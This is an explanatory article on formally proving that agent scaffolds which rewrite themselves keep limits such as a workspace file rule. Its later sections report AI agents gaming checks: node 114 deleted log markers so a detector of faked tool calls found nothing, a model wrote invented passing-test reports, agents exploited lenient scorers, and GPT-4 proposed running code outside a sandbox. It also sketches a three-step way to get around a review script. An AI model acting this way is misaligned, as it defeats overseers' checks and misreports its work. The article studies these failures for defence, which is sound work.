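# Verifying that self-modified agent scaffolds keep their safety properties

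## What an agent scaffold is and what would have to be proved

An AI agent is a language model joined to an ordinary computer program that lets the model act. The program gives the model its instructions, carries out some of the model's commands, and blocks others. Engineers call this program the agent's scaffold or, increasingly, its harness. Some agents, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrite their own scaffolds to work better. The scaffold also contains many of the agent's limits, so a rewrite that makes the agent faster can also weaken a limit. Verifying a self-modified scaffold means obtaining a machine-checkable guarantee that the new version still keeps to the limits. The methods come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that deals with mathematical proofs about programs.

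### Model, scaffold and sandbox

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file. To read one, it writes a request in an agreed format, and the scaffold opens the file and adds the contents to the model's next input. All the model's contact with the outside works this way. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on making agent skills portable, describes the scaffold as registering the tools, dispatching each call and controlling how much of the conversation the model receives.

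The exchange runs in a loop, and *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the phases that mainstream agents such as Claude Code and Codex share. The scaffold first sets up the system prompt (the standing instructions) and the tools. It then assembles the conversation so far, calls the model, and sends the output either to the user as finished work or to a tool. If it used a tool, it collects the result, compresses the accumulated text if it has grown too long, and repeats the loop. Typical tools read, write and search files, run shell commands, fetch web pages and start further agents.

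In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven such systems and found the same seven parts in each: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety and permissions, coordination of sub-agents, and ways to add extensions. The size of these parts varies widely between systems. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system, fits all seven into about 100 lines of Python. Its only tool is a command shell, and its safety measures are caps on cost and the number of steps. For safety, OpenAI's Codex has policy rules, a language model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox for three operating systems.

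A sandbox limits which files, network addresses and processes a program can reach. It lies beneath the scaffold because the operating system enforces it whatever the scaffold's code does. A permission check inside the scaffold is part of that code, so an agent allowed to edit the code can also change the check. However, the scaffold usually starts the sandbox and chooses its settings, so a rewrite can leave the sandbox intact and launch a command outside it.

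The sandbox can't enforce every limit on an agent, because the operating system's rules are written in terms of files, processes and connections. They can't express a rule like "send this email only after a person has approved the draft". Fred Schneider's 2000 paper *Enforceable Security Policies* points out that rules in the operating system's terms are coarse and often only approximate the rule that people want. The scaffold therefore has to enforce the finer rules.

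The model's weights, the numbers that training fixes, stay the same through all of this. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) compare the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to a workshop, where better tools extend what the same hands can do. They point out that current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so nobody examines a scaffold that changes between two assessments. They hypothesize that scaffold changes alone can keep extending what an agent can do, and they propose an experiment to test this but don't run it. There is some evidence that a scaffold's code matters more than its wording. Barbaste and colleagues cite a system that evolves scaffolds automatically, in which changes to the tools, memory and the code between model and tools improved performance, but changes to the system prompt alone did not.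 An agent seeking a better score therefore has reason to edit the code that contains its limits.

A "version" of a scaffold must be defined carefully, because a proof about a program's text covers only the text that actually runs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some writers distinguish the scaffold, which engineers assemble before the model runs, from the harness, which executes it. In practice, the two phases overlap because agents reassemble prompts and tools while they run.

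### The workspace rule

Suppose a company sets a coding agent to work on a project in the directory `/work` and requires that every file the agent reads be under `/work`. This workspace rule is a safety property, a statement that something forbidden never happens in any run of the program. "Safety" is a technical term here, and it applies regardless of how much harm a breach would do.

The formal definition treats a run as a sequence of events. A set of permitted runs Γ is a safety property if every run σ outside Γ goes wrong at some definite step i, after which no continuation τ can repair it:

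σ ∉ Γ ⟹ there is an i such that, for every τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

Here σ[..i] is the run up to step i. Once the agent has read the payroll file, nothing it does later makes the run acceptable. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider analyze a similar rule, that a program never writes to the boot sector of a disk. They list the forbidden events and call a program compliant if none of them occurs in any run, on any input. The workspace rule has the same form, and its forbidden events are reads of any file outside `/work`.

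The words "on any input" matter for agents because a proof about the scaffold can treat the model's output as input, which may be any text. The proof needs no knowledge of the model's weights, and it holds even if the model is confused or hostile.

Version 1 of the file-reading tool looks like this. The function `resolve` converts a path to the file's true location by following links and interpreting ".." ("go up one directory").

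```
def read_file(path):
    real = resolve(path)
    if not real.startswith("/work/"):
        return "refused"
    return open(real).read()
```

The agent looks for ways to save time. It notices that the operating system resolves every path anyway when it opens a file, so that version 1 does the job twice. It writes version 2:

```
def read_file(path):
    if not path.startswith("/work/"):
        return "refused"
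    return open(path).read()
```

The agent then runs the tests.

| Path requested | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `/work/notes.txt` | reads the file | reads the file |
| `/work/src/../notes.txt` | reads the file | reads the file |
| `/work/missing.txt` | reports an error | reports an error |
| `/etc/passwd` | refuses | refuses |
| `/work/../etc/passwd` | refuses | reads `/etc/passwd` |

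A test suite with the first four rows executes every line of version 2, including the refusal, and passes. Only the last row exposes the fault. The path begins with the text `/work/`, so the check succeeds, but the operating system then goes up one directory and down into `/etc`, to a system file that lists the machine's user accounts. Adding that row to the suite would catch only this trick. A link inside `/work` that points elsewhere also gets past version 2, and its path doesn't need to contain "..".

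Programmers have made this mistake for decades. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives almost the same code in Java, with the directory `/safe_dir/`, and recommends the same fix of resolving the path before checking it. The same mistake appears in LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. NVD's *CVE-2026-55443 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, reports that a LangChain file-search component checked the starting directory but not the search pattern or a matched file's actual location, so search patterns and links could reach files outside the permitted directory.

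### Proofs, and what Rice's theorem rules out

A proof about a program covers every input, whereas tests try only some. It needs a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program must or must not do. For this tool, the specification could be that for every path and every state of the file system, if `read_file(path)` opens a file, that file lies under `/work`. A proof is a finite list of steps that ends in this statement. Each step follows by a fixed rule from definitions, axioms or earlier steps. A proof checker is a program that checks whether every step follows the rules. It is much simpler than a program that has to find the proof.

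In version 1, only the last line opens a file, and the program gets there only if `real` begins with `/work/`. Since `resolve` returns a path without links or "..", such a path names a file under `/work`. For version 2, the same argument needs an extra step, "if the text begins with `/work/`, the file lies under `/work`". That step is false, so no valid proof can contain it. Programmers do not have to work out such steps by hand. Lean is a language for writing both programs and proofs. Its developers (2026) describe generators that turn code and specifications into a list of statements to prove, and they name Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust programs for this purpose.

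No program can correctly decide, for every new scaffold, whether it obeys the workspace rule, so an automatic inspector can't replace the proof. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It states that no procedure can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of what programs do when they run. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and some lack it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether the word `open` occurs in it.

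The proof works by reduction from the halting problem, the question whether a given program ever stops, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the general argument. It carries over to the workspace rule directly. Take any program A and input x. Write a new program T that first simulates A on x in memory, touching no files, and then, if the simulation ever ends, reads `/etc/passwd`. T breaks the rule exactly when A stops on x. An inspector that judged T correctly would thereby settle whether A stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure settles this in general. (Real computers have finite memory, which makes the question decidable in principle. But the number of states to search doubles with every added bit, so this is little comfort.)

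The theorem rules out only a procedure that must answer for every program and never be wrong in either direction. Hamlen and colleagues make the same demand when they define enforcement before a program runs. The analyser must accept every compliant program and reject all others, so the rules it can enforce are exactly the decidable ones. The obstacle disappears if the analyser is allowed to reject some compliant programs. In proof-carrying code, whoever writes a program supplies a proof for it, and a checker rejects any program that arrives without one, even if it is harmless. An agent held to this standard loses some good rewrites because it cannot prove them safe.

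*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for whole AI systems. It shows that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI will always satisfy a given judge, and recommends building systems with guarantees from the ground up. Scaffolds are a good place to try this because the agent writes the successor and can choose a style that makes the proof easy.

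### Three questions that an accepted proof leaves open or half open

The specification must match the rule that people had in mind. Version 2 satisfies the specification "every path that `read_file` accepts begins with `/work/`", so a checker would be right to accept the proof. But this specification only restricts the text of the path, and the company cares about which files the agent can read. A smaller mistake, leaving out the final slash, would also let `/workshop/salaries` pass. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry from the Spanish cybersecurity institute, records a flaw of this type in the reference file server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. An agent could also prove that version 2 obeys the workspace rule provided no path contains ".." or runs through a link. That statement is true but useless, because nothing ensures that paths meet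 the condition.

The same gap appears in mathematics. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu argue in *ProofGate* that reported success rates of AI theorem provers do not separate whether the proof is genuine, whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, and whether the problem has any content. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found Lean useful for refuting one of their conjectures, but it could not check the modelling assumptions on which their argument rests. For scaffolds, the company therefore has to write the specification itself and accept only proofs of exactly that statement.

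The proof shows that the new code meets the specification, but only relative to a trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. For version 1, the base includes the proof checker, the language's interpreter, the operating system, and the description of `resolve` that the proof relies on. It also includes the easily missed assumption that no other process swaps a directory for a link between the second line and the last. If one does, even version 1 reads the wrong file.

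*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, gives good evidence of how much this residue matters. It describes an attack on lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. One of the library's main theorems states that decompressing a compressed file of under a gigabyte gives back the original. The blogger had a Claude agent feed the library malformed data. About 105 million runs turned up no memory errors in the verified code, but they did turn up one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every Lean program depends. They also turned up a crash in the part of the library that reads archive headers, for which nobody had written any theorem. This is a strong result for verification, but an attacker could use a definition of the trusted base, or a list of the missing specifications,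 to work out where to look for such failures.

An agent that can write to the checker, the specification file, or the script that acts on the checker's verdict can get a change accepted without a proof. Read-only permissions prevent this direct tampering, but an agent could still exploit flaws in the checker. Lean's release note for version 4.32.1 (2026) reports a bug that let a malicious program trick Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, into accepting any theorem, including a contradiction. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where, the note adds, it already had more direct ways to cheat.

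Lean's *Comparator*, a separate judge for proofs from untrusted sources, was immune to this bug. It depends on a sandboxing tool and can also run a second, independently written kernel. But separation does not remove every flaw in a kernel. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account of another July 2026 case, in which Lean accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The proof exploited a kernel bug, which the developers fixed an hour after the report. One of the two bettors in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* expects more such cases, because developers will train models against proof checkers and such training regularly produces models that cheat. It seems right to plan for such cheating when verifying a self-modifying agent.

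### Which limits are candidates for proof

Limits on access are the easiest. A rule about files, network addresses or tools forbids certain events, and Schneider classes all access control as a safety property. Rules may also depend on what has happened earlier. Schneider's example forbids sending any message after reading a file, and a monitor for it only has to record whether a read has occurred. A spending limit works the same way, with a running total that must stay below the budget at every step. Mini-SWE-Agent's two caps are of this kind. Such rules are probably becoming more common, since Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of the same agents a quarter apart and found developers moving behavioural rules out of prompt text and into configuration, where a program can read them.

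Some precise requirements are not safety properties. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not one, because at any moment the answer may still come, but adding a deadline of ten seconds makes it one. Secrecy is not a safety property either. Whether an agent's messages reveal the contents of a file depends on what it would have sent had the contents been different, so no single run shows a breach. SoS-VO's *Science of Security Historical Perspective* lists the absence of correlation between two values among the policies that no monitor can enforce exactly. Engineers can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages after reading the file, and accept that it also blocks harmless messages.

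Honesty and good judgement pose an earlier problem, that of stating what to prove, because nobody can list the forbidden events. Whether a sentence deceives depends on what the reader will take from it and on what is true, and neither appears in the scaffold's code. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* takes its judge as given and does not address how to specify the right one. A proof can establish that a scaffold passes every message through a reviewer before sending it, but the reviewer's ability to spot a lie would remain part of the trusted base.

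## The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Infinity Machine: agents that edit their own scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold and selects among the rewrites by testing them. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named it after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes its code only after proving the change beneficial. They consider such proofs impossible in practice because the value of a new tool depends on how a particular model handles it, so they use benchmark scores instead. That is a good reason to give up on proofs of usefulness, but it doesn't apply to safety properties. For example, whether a file-reading tool stays under `/work` doesn't depend on how well the model uses it.

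### One generation, step by step

A run starts from one agent with a frozen model and two tools: a command shell and an editor that can view, create or overwrite whole files. Each of the 80 iterations produces one new version of the agent.

The first step is to choose a parent from the archive, the store of earlier versions. The program draws parents at random, with weights that favour high scores and neglected versions:

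w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of benchmark tasks the version solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. A version that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth and has no children gets about 0.05, so the program picks it about a tenth as often. If the better version then has four children that can still edit code, its weight drops to 0.1, and the program picks the weaker one about half as often as the better one.

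Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It receives the parent's code, the log of the failed task, the attempted fix, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. It chooses one general improvement and writes it up as a GitHub-style feature request. The parent then implements the request in its own code, as it would any other coding task. In one such step, the agent removed the editor's command for overwriting a whole file and added one that replaces a single passage of text. The new command fails unless that passage occurs exactly once. Many later improvements built on this version.

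The program scores the child on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects with tests that show whether a fix works. Because full evaluations are expensive, the child first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two, it attempts another 140.

Finally, the child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase. About half the children pass. A low score doesn't exclude a child, since weak children sometimes have strong descendants. Losing a safety check doesn't exclude it either, because the acceptance rule doesn't include limits.

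The starting agent had few restrictions that self-modification could remove. Its editor accepts any absolute path and checks little more than whether the file exists, and its shell can read anything in the surrounding container. A proof about a `read_file` function would guarantee little in such a scaffold unless it also covered the shell.

### What the gains amount to

The best version solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, against 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These results are from 2025, with models of that time. One SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

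Later systems score much higher, partly because they start from better models. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent compares its failures across several tasks and with the attempts of other lineages before it edits itself. Scaffold changes alone raised the Polyglot score of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3%, and the same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) quotes 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine and 56.7% for the earlier Huxley-Gödel Machine on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists 75.4% on SWE-bench Verified for Live-SWE-agent, which makes new tools while it works and scores 70.6% without them.

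Some of the gain in such experiments comes from testing versions on the same tasks used to select them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot version scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to guide the search, but 30.7% on the whole benchmark. Gains also transfer unevenly between models. The scaffold that evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%, while the one that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini added little more than a point to either Claude model's score. Darzi and colleagues kept separate tasks for the final measurement and started from a simple scaffold that writes a solution, runs the tests and retries once. Scaffold edits from their best method raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 57.4% to 65.2% on Polyglot, which is a real gain but far from a doubling.

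These results bear on the proposal of Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues to audit scaffolds as well as weights. Their argument starts from a simple sum. If round t of revision raises a quality score by η_t, and the score starts at V₀ and cannot exceed B, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

so the gains must shrink towards zero. The bound B depends on which changes the agent can reach, and a new tool can extend them. Their example is an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation and can then check patches that it couldn't check before. On their assumptions a frozen model still fixes a final ceiling, but progress below that ceiling can speed up whenever the scaffold improves.

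Their own data can't settle the matter, because the amount of code changed falls from commit to commit both in 401 sessions with AI agents and in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives better evidence for the practical conclusion, since the same weights solved 20% of the tasks with one scaffold and 50% with another. Assessing the first agent would have taught an evaluator little about the last. When Zhang and colleagues let the starting agent make all the modifications, the best score was 39.0%, which suggests that the edits also made the agent better at editing. They report repeat runs only for Polyglot, so the size of the difference between 39.0% and 50% is uncertain.

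Auditing limits is worthwhile whether or not capability is still growing, because one edit can remove a path check.

### Agents that rewrite instructions

SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, follows a single line of descent in which the best version so far makes the next one. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) reports a rise from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. The agent can edit its whole Python codebase, including its prompts, and in practice much of the change can be to the prompts. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), which studies how poisoned benchmarks corrupt such agents, describes SICA's self-improvement as adding natural-language directives to its coder's prompt.

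*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine to tasks other than coding. It combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that writes the modifications into one editable program, so a version can also change the procedure and instructions used to produce its successors.

Changing the instructions can't invalidate a proof that covers every possible model output. But if the workspace rule exists only as a sentence in the prompt, a rewrite can delete it, and then nothing will stop the read.

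### Containers, time limits and archives

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent and self-modification in an isolated container with a strict time limit and kept a record of the changes, but each of these protections offers only a narrow guarantee.

| Protection | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Programs inside reach only the files and network addresses the operator provides, if the container software works correctly | Misuse of those files and addresses |
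| Time limit | Each execution ends | Damage before the limit |
| Archive of versions | The operator can trace a version's changes and return to an earlier one | Effects elsewhere, such as a message already sent |

They also monitored the agents' code and found no sign of harmful behaviour in the main experiments. This monitoring is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the next version of an agent will be safe.

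A problem did appear in a side experiment that aimed to fix a fault in the model. When its input grew long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text, including reports of passing tests that it had never run. To detect this, the scaffold put special markers in the log at every real tool call, and a checking function searched the model's own text for them, because a model that imitates tool calls also copies the markers. A version could earn one point for avoiding such imitation and a second for using real tools throughout.

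One version, node 114, earned the full two points after two modifications. It deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model's fault remained, but the function no longer had any markers to find. The new code carries the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers", which a hurried reviewer could easily mistake for tidying. Another version, node 96, worked on the fault itself by stripping invented tool calls from the output, and scored 1.67.

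Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the checking function because agents gamed the score more often when they could read it. But the function relied on markers from code that the agent could edit. To be secure, a check must also get its evidence from a source the agent can't edit.

The earliest of these systems also proposed code that removed a protection. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), GPT-4 improved a short program whose job was to improve other programs. In one test, the prompt made it clear that generated code should run in a sandbox. The researchers ran none of the resulting code, but measured the rate of unsafe proposals by searching for `use_sandbox=False` or `exec(`, a Python command that runs a string as code. In one example, GPT-4 proposed ranking all candidate solutions outside the sandbox and then running the best few inside it, by which point any harmful candidate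 would already have run outside it.

Such a search gives only a rough rate, because it counts forbidden lines that never run and misses a forbidden setting written with spaces around the equals sign.

### The Infinity Machine's fixed kernel

Zhang and colleagues suggested giving a self-improving system an unmodifiable part that evaluates the rest and can halt it. The Infinity Machine, a research agent for problems whose answers a program can check, has such a part. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) divides the system into a kernel, which the agent can't write to, and a "genome", which it can. (This kernel is unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker.) The genome holds the prompts, tools, skills, a list of lessons from earlier runs, and the procedure for proposing changes. Anything that would let the agent alter its own grade belongs in the kernel, which holds the scoring programs, the hidden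 test data, the archive, the budget and the rules for accepting changes.

A self-modification begins when a model called the meta agent reads the records of recent runs. It proposes one edit, together with the evidence for it and a prediction of what it will fix. The kernel then applies these tests:

- The edit may touch at most 12 files, all in the genome, and every kernel file must remain identical to the last byte.
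- The new version must not score more than 0.03 below the current one, either on the tasks used for development or on tasks held back from it.
- It may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run.
- If its score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds it for a person to review.

The byte comparison is the strictest of these. It compares only text, so a program can do it without error, and it rejects every change to the kernel, good or bad. But it gives no assurance about the genome. Suppose the file-reading tool from the running example were in the genome and the agent submitted version 2, which doesn't resolve the path. The edit changes one permitted file, makes the tool slightly faster and loses no points on ordinary tasks, so the kernel would accept it. The company's payroll file would be safe only if the container didn't include it.

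Containers provide most of this system's protection. Each agent runs in a fresh container without the kernel's code, passwords or hidden data and, by default, without network access. The kernel also records tool calls itself instead of relying on the agent's report, so an agent couldn't repeat node 114's trick by deleting its own log entries.

Under hidden grading, agents see a public score but are judged on a private one. This works best when the grader can withhold data, such as later telescope observations that test a claimed planet detection. For problems with an exact checker, the private score comes from running the same checker again, so any flaw an agent finds in the checker affects both scores.

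Ganesan reports four cases in which agents exploited lenient scoring programs, and concedes that two verifiers remained exploitable for a full iteration. One task asked for the smallest neural network that adds ten-digit numbers. An agent reduced its network's parameter count from five to one by writing the other four parameters as constants in the code, which the scoring program didn't count. In a search for planets, an agent noted that the scoring program didn't limit the number of certain weak signals, and submitted 279 of them. Both agents openly described the loophole, so reading their notes would have been an easy defence. These were flawed answers to research problems rather than scaffold edits, but the same kind of scoring determines which scaffold edits are kept.

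Human review of large gains can leave self-written changes unchecked. In the only full test of such a change, the current version already scored 0.927 out of 1 on the development tasks and 1.000 on the others, so no successor could have gained the 0.3 needed to trigger review. The review would also miss an edit that weakens a limit without changing the score.

The change failed that test. It added four lessons to the agent's list and raised the development score to 0.944, but it doubled the running cost, which put it over the limit. All the system's research results therefore came from the original genome. Ganesan saw no attempt to escape a container or read hidden data, but did not search the logs systematically for such attempts. The design is sensible, but it has been tested on little self-modification so far.

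### Why enforcement has to lie outside the agent's code

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical argument for a boundary of this kind. They consider a program that can read its own source, simulate itself for a limited time, evaluate the result and output a modified successor. If e is the program's source, f_T simulates it for T steps, V evaluates the simulation and M makes the change, then the successor is

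e′ = M(V(f_T(e)))

The functions V and M are part of the source. The main theorem is that a finite chain of such steps can lead from the starting program to any source code. The proof first uses a modifier that runs through every possible string, storing each as harmless data, until it reaches the desired program. One last step outputs that program as the successor.

The corollary, "no internal hard invariants", is that some chain of modifications can rewrite any part of the source that encodes a safety rule. An evaluator that vetoes such changes doesn't help, since another chain can rewrite the evaluator. Only something the program can't write to, such as an external runtime, hardware or an institution, can preserve the rule unconditionally.

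A program can replace even the code that carries out its modifications, in three steps, without breaking itself. Suppose a scaffold's review script forbids changes to `read_file`. The agent could first save a new, permissive review script as an unused file, then change the setting that names the script to run, and finally overwrite the old script. None of these steps changes `read_file`, but after the third the agent can edit it freely.

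The theorem describes only what a program could become under some choice of V and M, so it shows less than the corollary's name suggests. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang acknowledge that a program with a strict evaluator may never take the path in question. In the example, a review script that also protected itself and its setting would block the second step.

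An agent's own acceptance test can, in principle, preserve a rule through every self-modification. Suppose version 0 obeys the workspace rule and accepts a successor only with a valid proof that the successor obeys the rule and applies the same acceptance test. Then version 1 has both properties and, by induction, so does every later version. The corollary doesn't contradict this.

The induction depends on every change going through the acceptance test. An agent with an unrestricted shell can write directly to the scaffold's files, so the test never runs. A bug in the test would have the same effect. File permissions set by the operating system block such writes whatever the scaffold's code contains. This reason for external enforcement is independent of the theorem and stronger in practice, because nobody has to show that every path through a changing program leads to the check.

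### What a proof adds, and what a fixed kernel costs

If the container already keeps the agent away from the payroll file, a proof that `read_file` obeys the workspace rule adds only a second layer of protection. For limits on files and addresses, a correctly configured container takes less work than a proof and covers every tool, including the shell. A developer who needs only these limits should probably start with the container.

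Proofs become useful for rules that the container can't express, such as requiring a person to approve each email before it goes out. The developer could put the mail program in the kernel, where it would enforce the rule but the agent could never improve it. Or the developer could let the agent edit the mail program, as long as each new version came with a proof that it sends only approved drafts. The proof checker, the specification and the means of recording approvals must then be outside the agent's reach, and the container must still block the agent from every other route to the mail server.

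The Infinity Machine shows a drawback of not letting agents edit such code. Its kernel chooses a named strategy for each attempt at a problem, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite". In the first 16 runs, only one strategy produced any improvement, and the conservative ones sometimes returned the starting solution unchanged. The agent could not replace the kernel's list of strategies, so the operator did it by hand. In the next session, the system worked on a quantum computing problem and lowered a published bound from 12 to 10. A bug in two kernel programs also kept the records of the first 16 runs out of the system's memory until the operator fixed it.

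The strategies could probably move into the genome without risk, and Ganesan plans to let the agent propose new ones through the same acceptance tests. Other kernel code is riskier to let the agent edit. One container had a fixed memory limit of 2 gigabytes, which killed a valid calculation. An agent that could edit the code for launching containers might have fixed this, but the same code controls whether hidden data is visible inside. The byte comparison has to forbid both raising the limit and exposing the data. A proof checker could accept the first change and reject the second if the specification required two safety properties: that no agent's container ever includes the hidden data, and that total memory stays below a set amount.

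Such proofs would be useful even if only people edited the kernel. Ganesan wrote the Infinity Machine's harness with Claude's help and repaired it throughout the experiments. So a kernel that the agent cannot edit is still a changing program, partly written by a model, and each repair could open a gap in the boundary.

A proof that the kernel computed the score as specified would not have prevented the system's most instructive error, because the error was in the specification. In one run, an agent chose its own problem and wrote the scoring rule. The task was to find a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of 31 items in order, with fewer than the record 180 comparisons. The agent entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364.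 The kernel's validation, an adversarial audit by a second agent and an independent check of the final answer all missed the mistake.

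## Packet filters and proof-carrying code

The idea of letting an untrusted party replace a program, provided each new version comes with a proof, is from operating systems. Necula and Lee (1996) called it proof-carrying code in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* and tried it on packet filters. A packet filter is a short routine that examines each incoming network packet and decides whether an application wants it. Filters run fastest inside the operating system's kernel, but running an untrusted filter there is dangerous because kernel code can overwrite any memory on the machine.

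The defences available in 1996 all slowed filters down. The Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF) interpreted a filter one instruction at a time and checked its memory accesses as it ran. Software fault isolation inserted checks into the machine code. The SPIN operating system accepted only extensions written in a safe subset of the language Modula-3, whose compiler adds bounds checks. In Necula and Lee's method, the kernel checks a proof once, when it loads the filter, and then runs the filter at full speed.

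### From the policy to a checked proof

The kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy. For packet filters, the policy allows reads only from the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and writes only to the scratch area. Every jump must go forward, which guarantees that the filter terminates. The policy also contains the logical rules a proof may use and a precondition, which states what the kernel guarantees whenever it calls the filter. For example, the kernel guarantees that a particular register holds the packet's length, which is at least 64 bytes.

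A program called a verification-condition generator then turns the filter into a logical statement. If the statement is true, the filter obeys the policy. The generator starts at the last instruction and works backwards, computing what must be true before each instruction for the rest of the run to be safe.

| Instruction | What must hold before it |
|---|---|
| Return | The policy's requirement on the final state (for packet filters, nothing) |
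| Add: d = s + n | The later condition, with s + n written in place of d |
| Load d from address a | a is readable, and the later condition holds with the contents of a in place of d |
| Store v at address a | a is writable, and the later condition holds for the changed memory |
| Jump if s = 0 | If s = 0, the condition at the jump's target; otherwise, the condition at the next instruction |

The statement to prove is that, for all register values and all memory contents,

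precondition ⟹ condition before the first instruction

Necula and Lee work through a small example in which a process may update its own entry in a kernel table. The entry has a tag at address a and a data word at a + 8, and the process may write the data word only if the tag isn't zero. Their sample program computes a + 8, subtracts 8 again to find the tag, and tests the tag before writing. The generator produces three requirements:

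- a + 8 is readable.
- a + 8 − 8 is readable.
- If the word at a + 8 − 8 isn't zero, a + 8 is writable.

The precondition guarantees the same things, but with a instead of a + 8 − 8, so the proof has to show that a + 8 − 8 = a. This needs an argument because the machine's numbers wrap around at 2⁶⁴. The policy's rule for this equality applies only if a is a valid 64-bit value, which the precondition also guarantees.

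The producer has to find the proof. Necula and Lee used their own theorem prover, which they call a toy. It took 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it succeeded without help. When it couldn't complete a proof, a programmer had to add a fact of arithmetic, such as that a number greater than 0 is also at least 0.

The kernel receives the machine code and the proof together. It regenerates the condition from the code and checks that the proof establishes exactly that condition. By Necula and Lee's safety theorem, a program that passes this check never makes a forbidden read or write, as long as the kernel starts it in a state that satisfies the precondition.

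### Sizes, times and speeds

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for a 175 MHz DEC Alpha.

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

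The proofs were about three times as large as the code, but the filters ran about ten times as fast as BPF filters, about 25% faster than filters with software fault isolation, and also faster than the Modula-3 versions. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so this took less than half a minute in every case.

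The comparison with fault isolation is the fairest because Necula and Lee added its run-time checks to the same assembly code. The margins over BPF and Modula-3 also reflect the difference between hand-tuned machine code and, respectively, an interpreter and a 1990s compiler.

None of the four filters contains a loop. To prove something about a loop, the producer needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every iteration. Necula and Lee wrote invariants by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine, and the proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. They considered finding invariants the main obstacle to automatic proof. An agent's scaffold is a loop, but its access limits often need only simple invariants. The workspace rule needs hardly any, because `read_file` checks the path and opens the file within one call. For a spending limit, the invariant is that total spending is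 within the limit.

Proofs can also become very large. The jump rule copies the condition for the rest of the program into both cases, so twenty consecutive tests whose branches rejoin could produce about a million copies. Necula and Lee did not encounter this problem in their small programs. They suggest stating invariants at intermediate points, which splits one large proof into several small ones.

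### The condition for the workspace rule

The same backward method works for the two versions of `read_file`. Let loc(p) be the true location of the file that the operating system opens when it receives the path p, and let W(q) mean that the text q begins with `/work/`. The company's policy allows a call to `open(p)` only if W(loc(p)) holds. It also has an axiom about `resolve`, which returns a path free of links and "..":

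loc(resolve(p)) = resolve(p)

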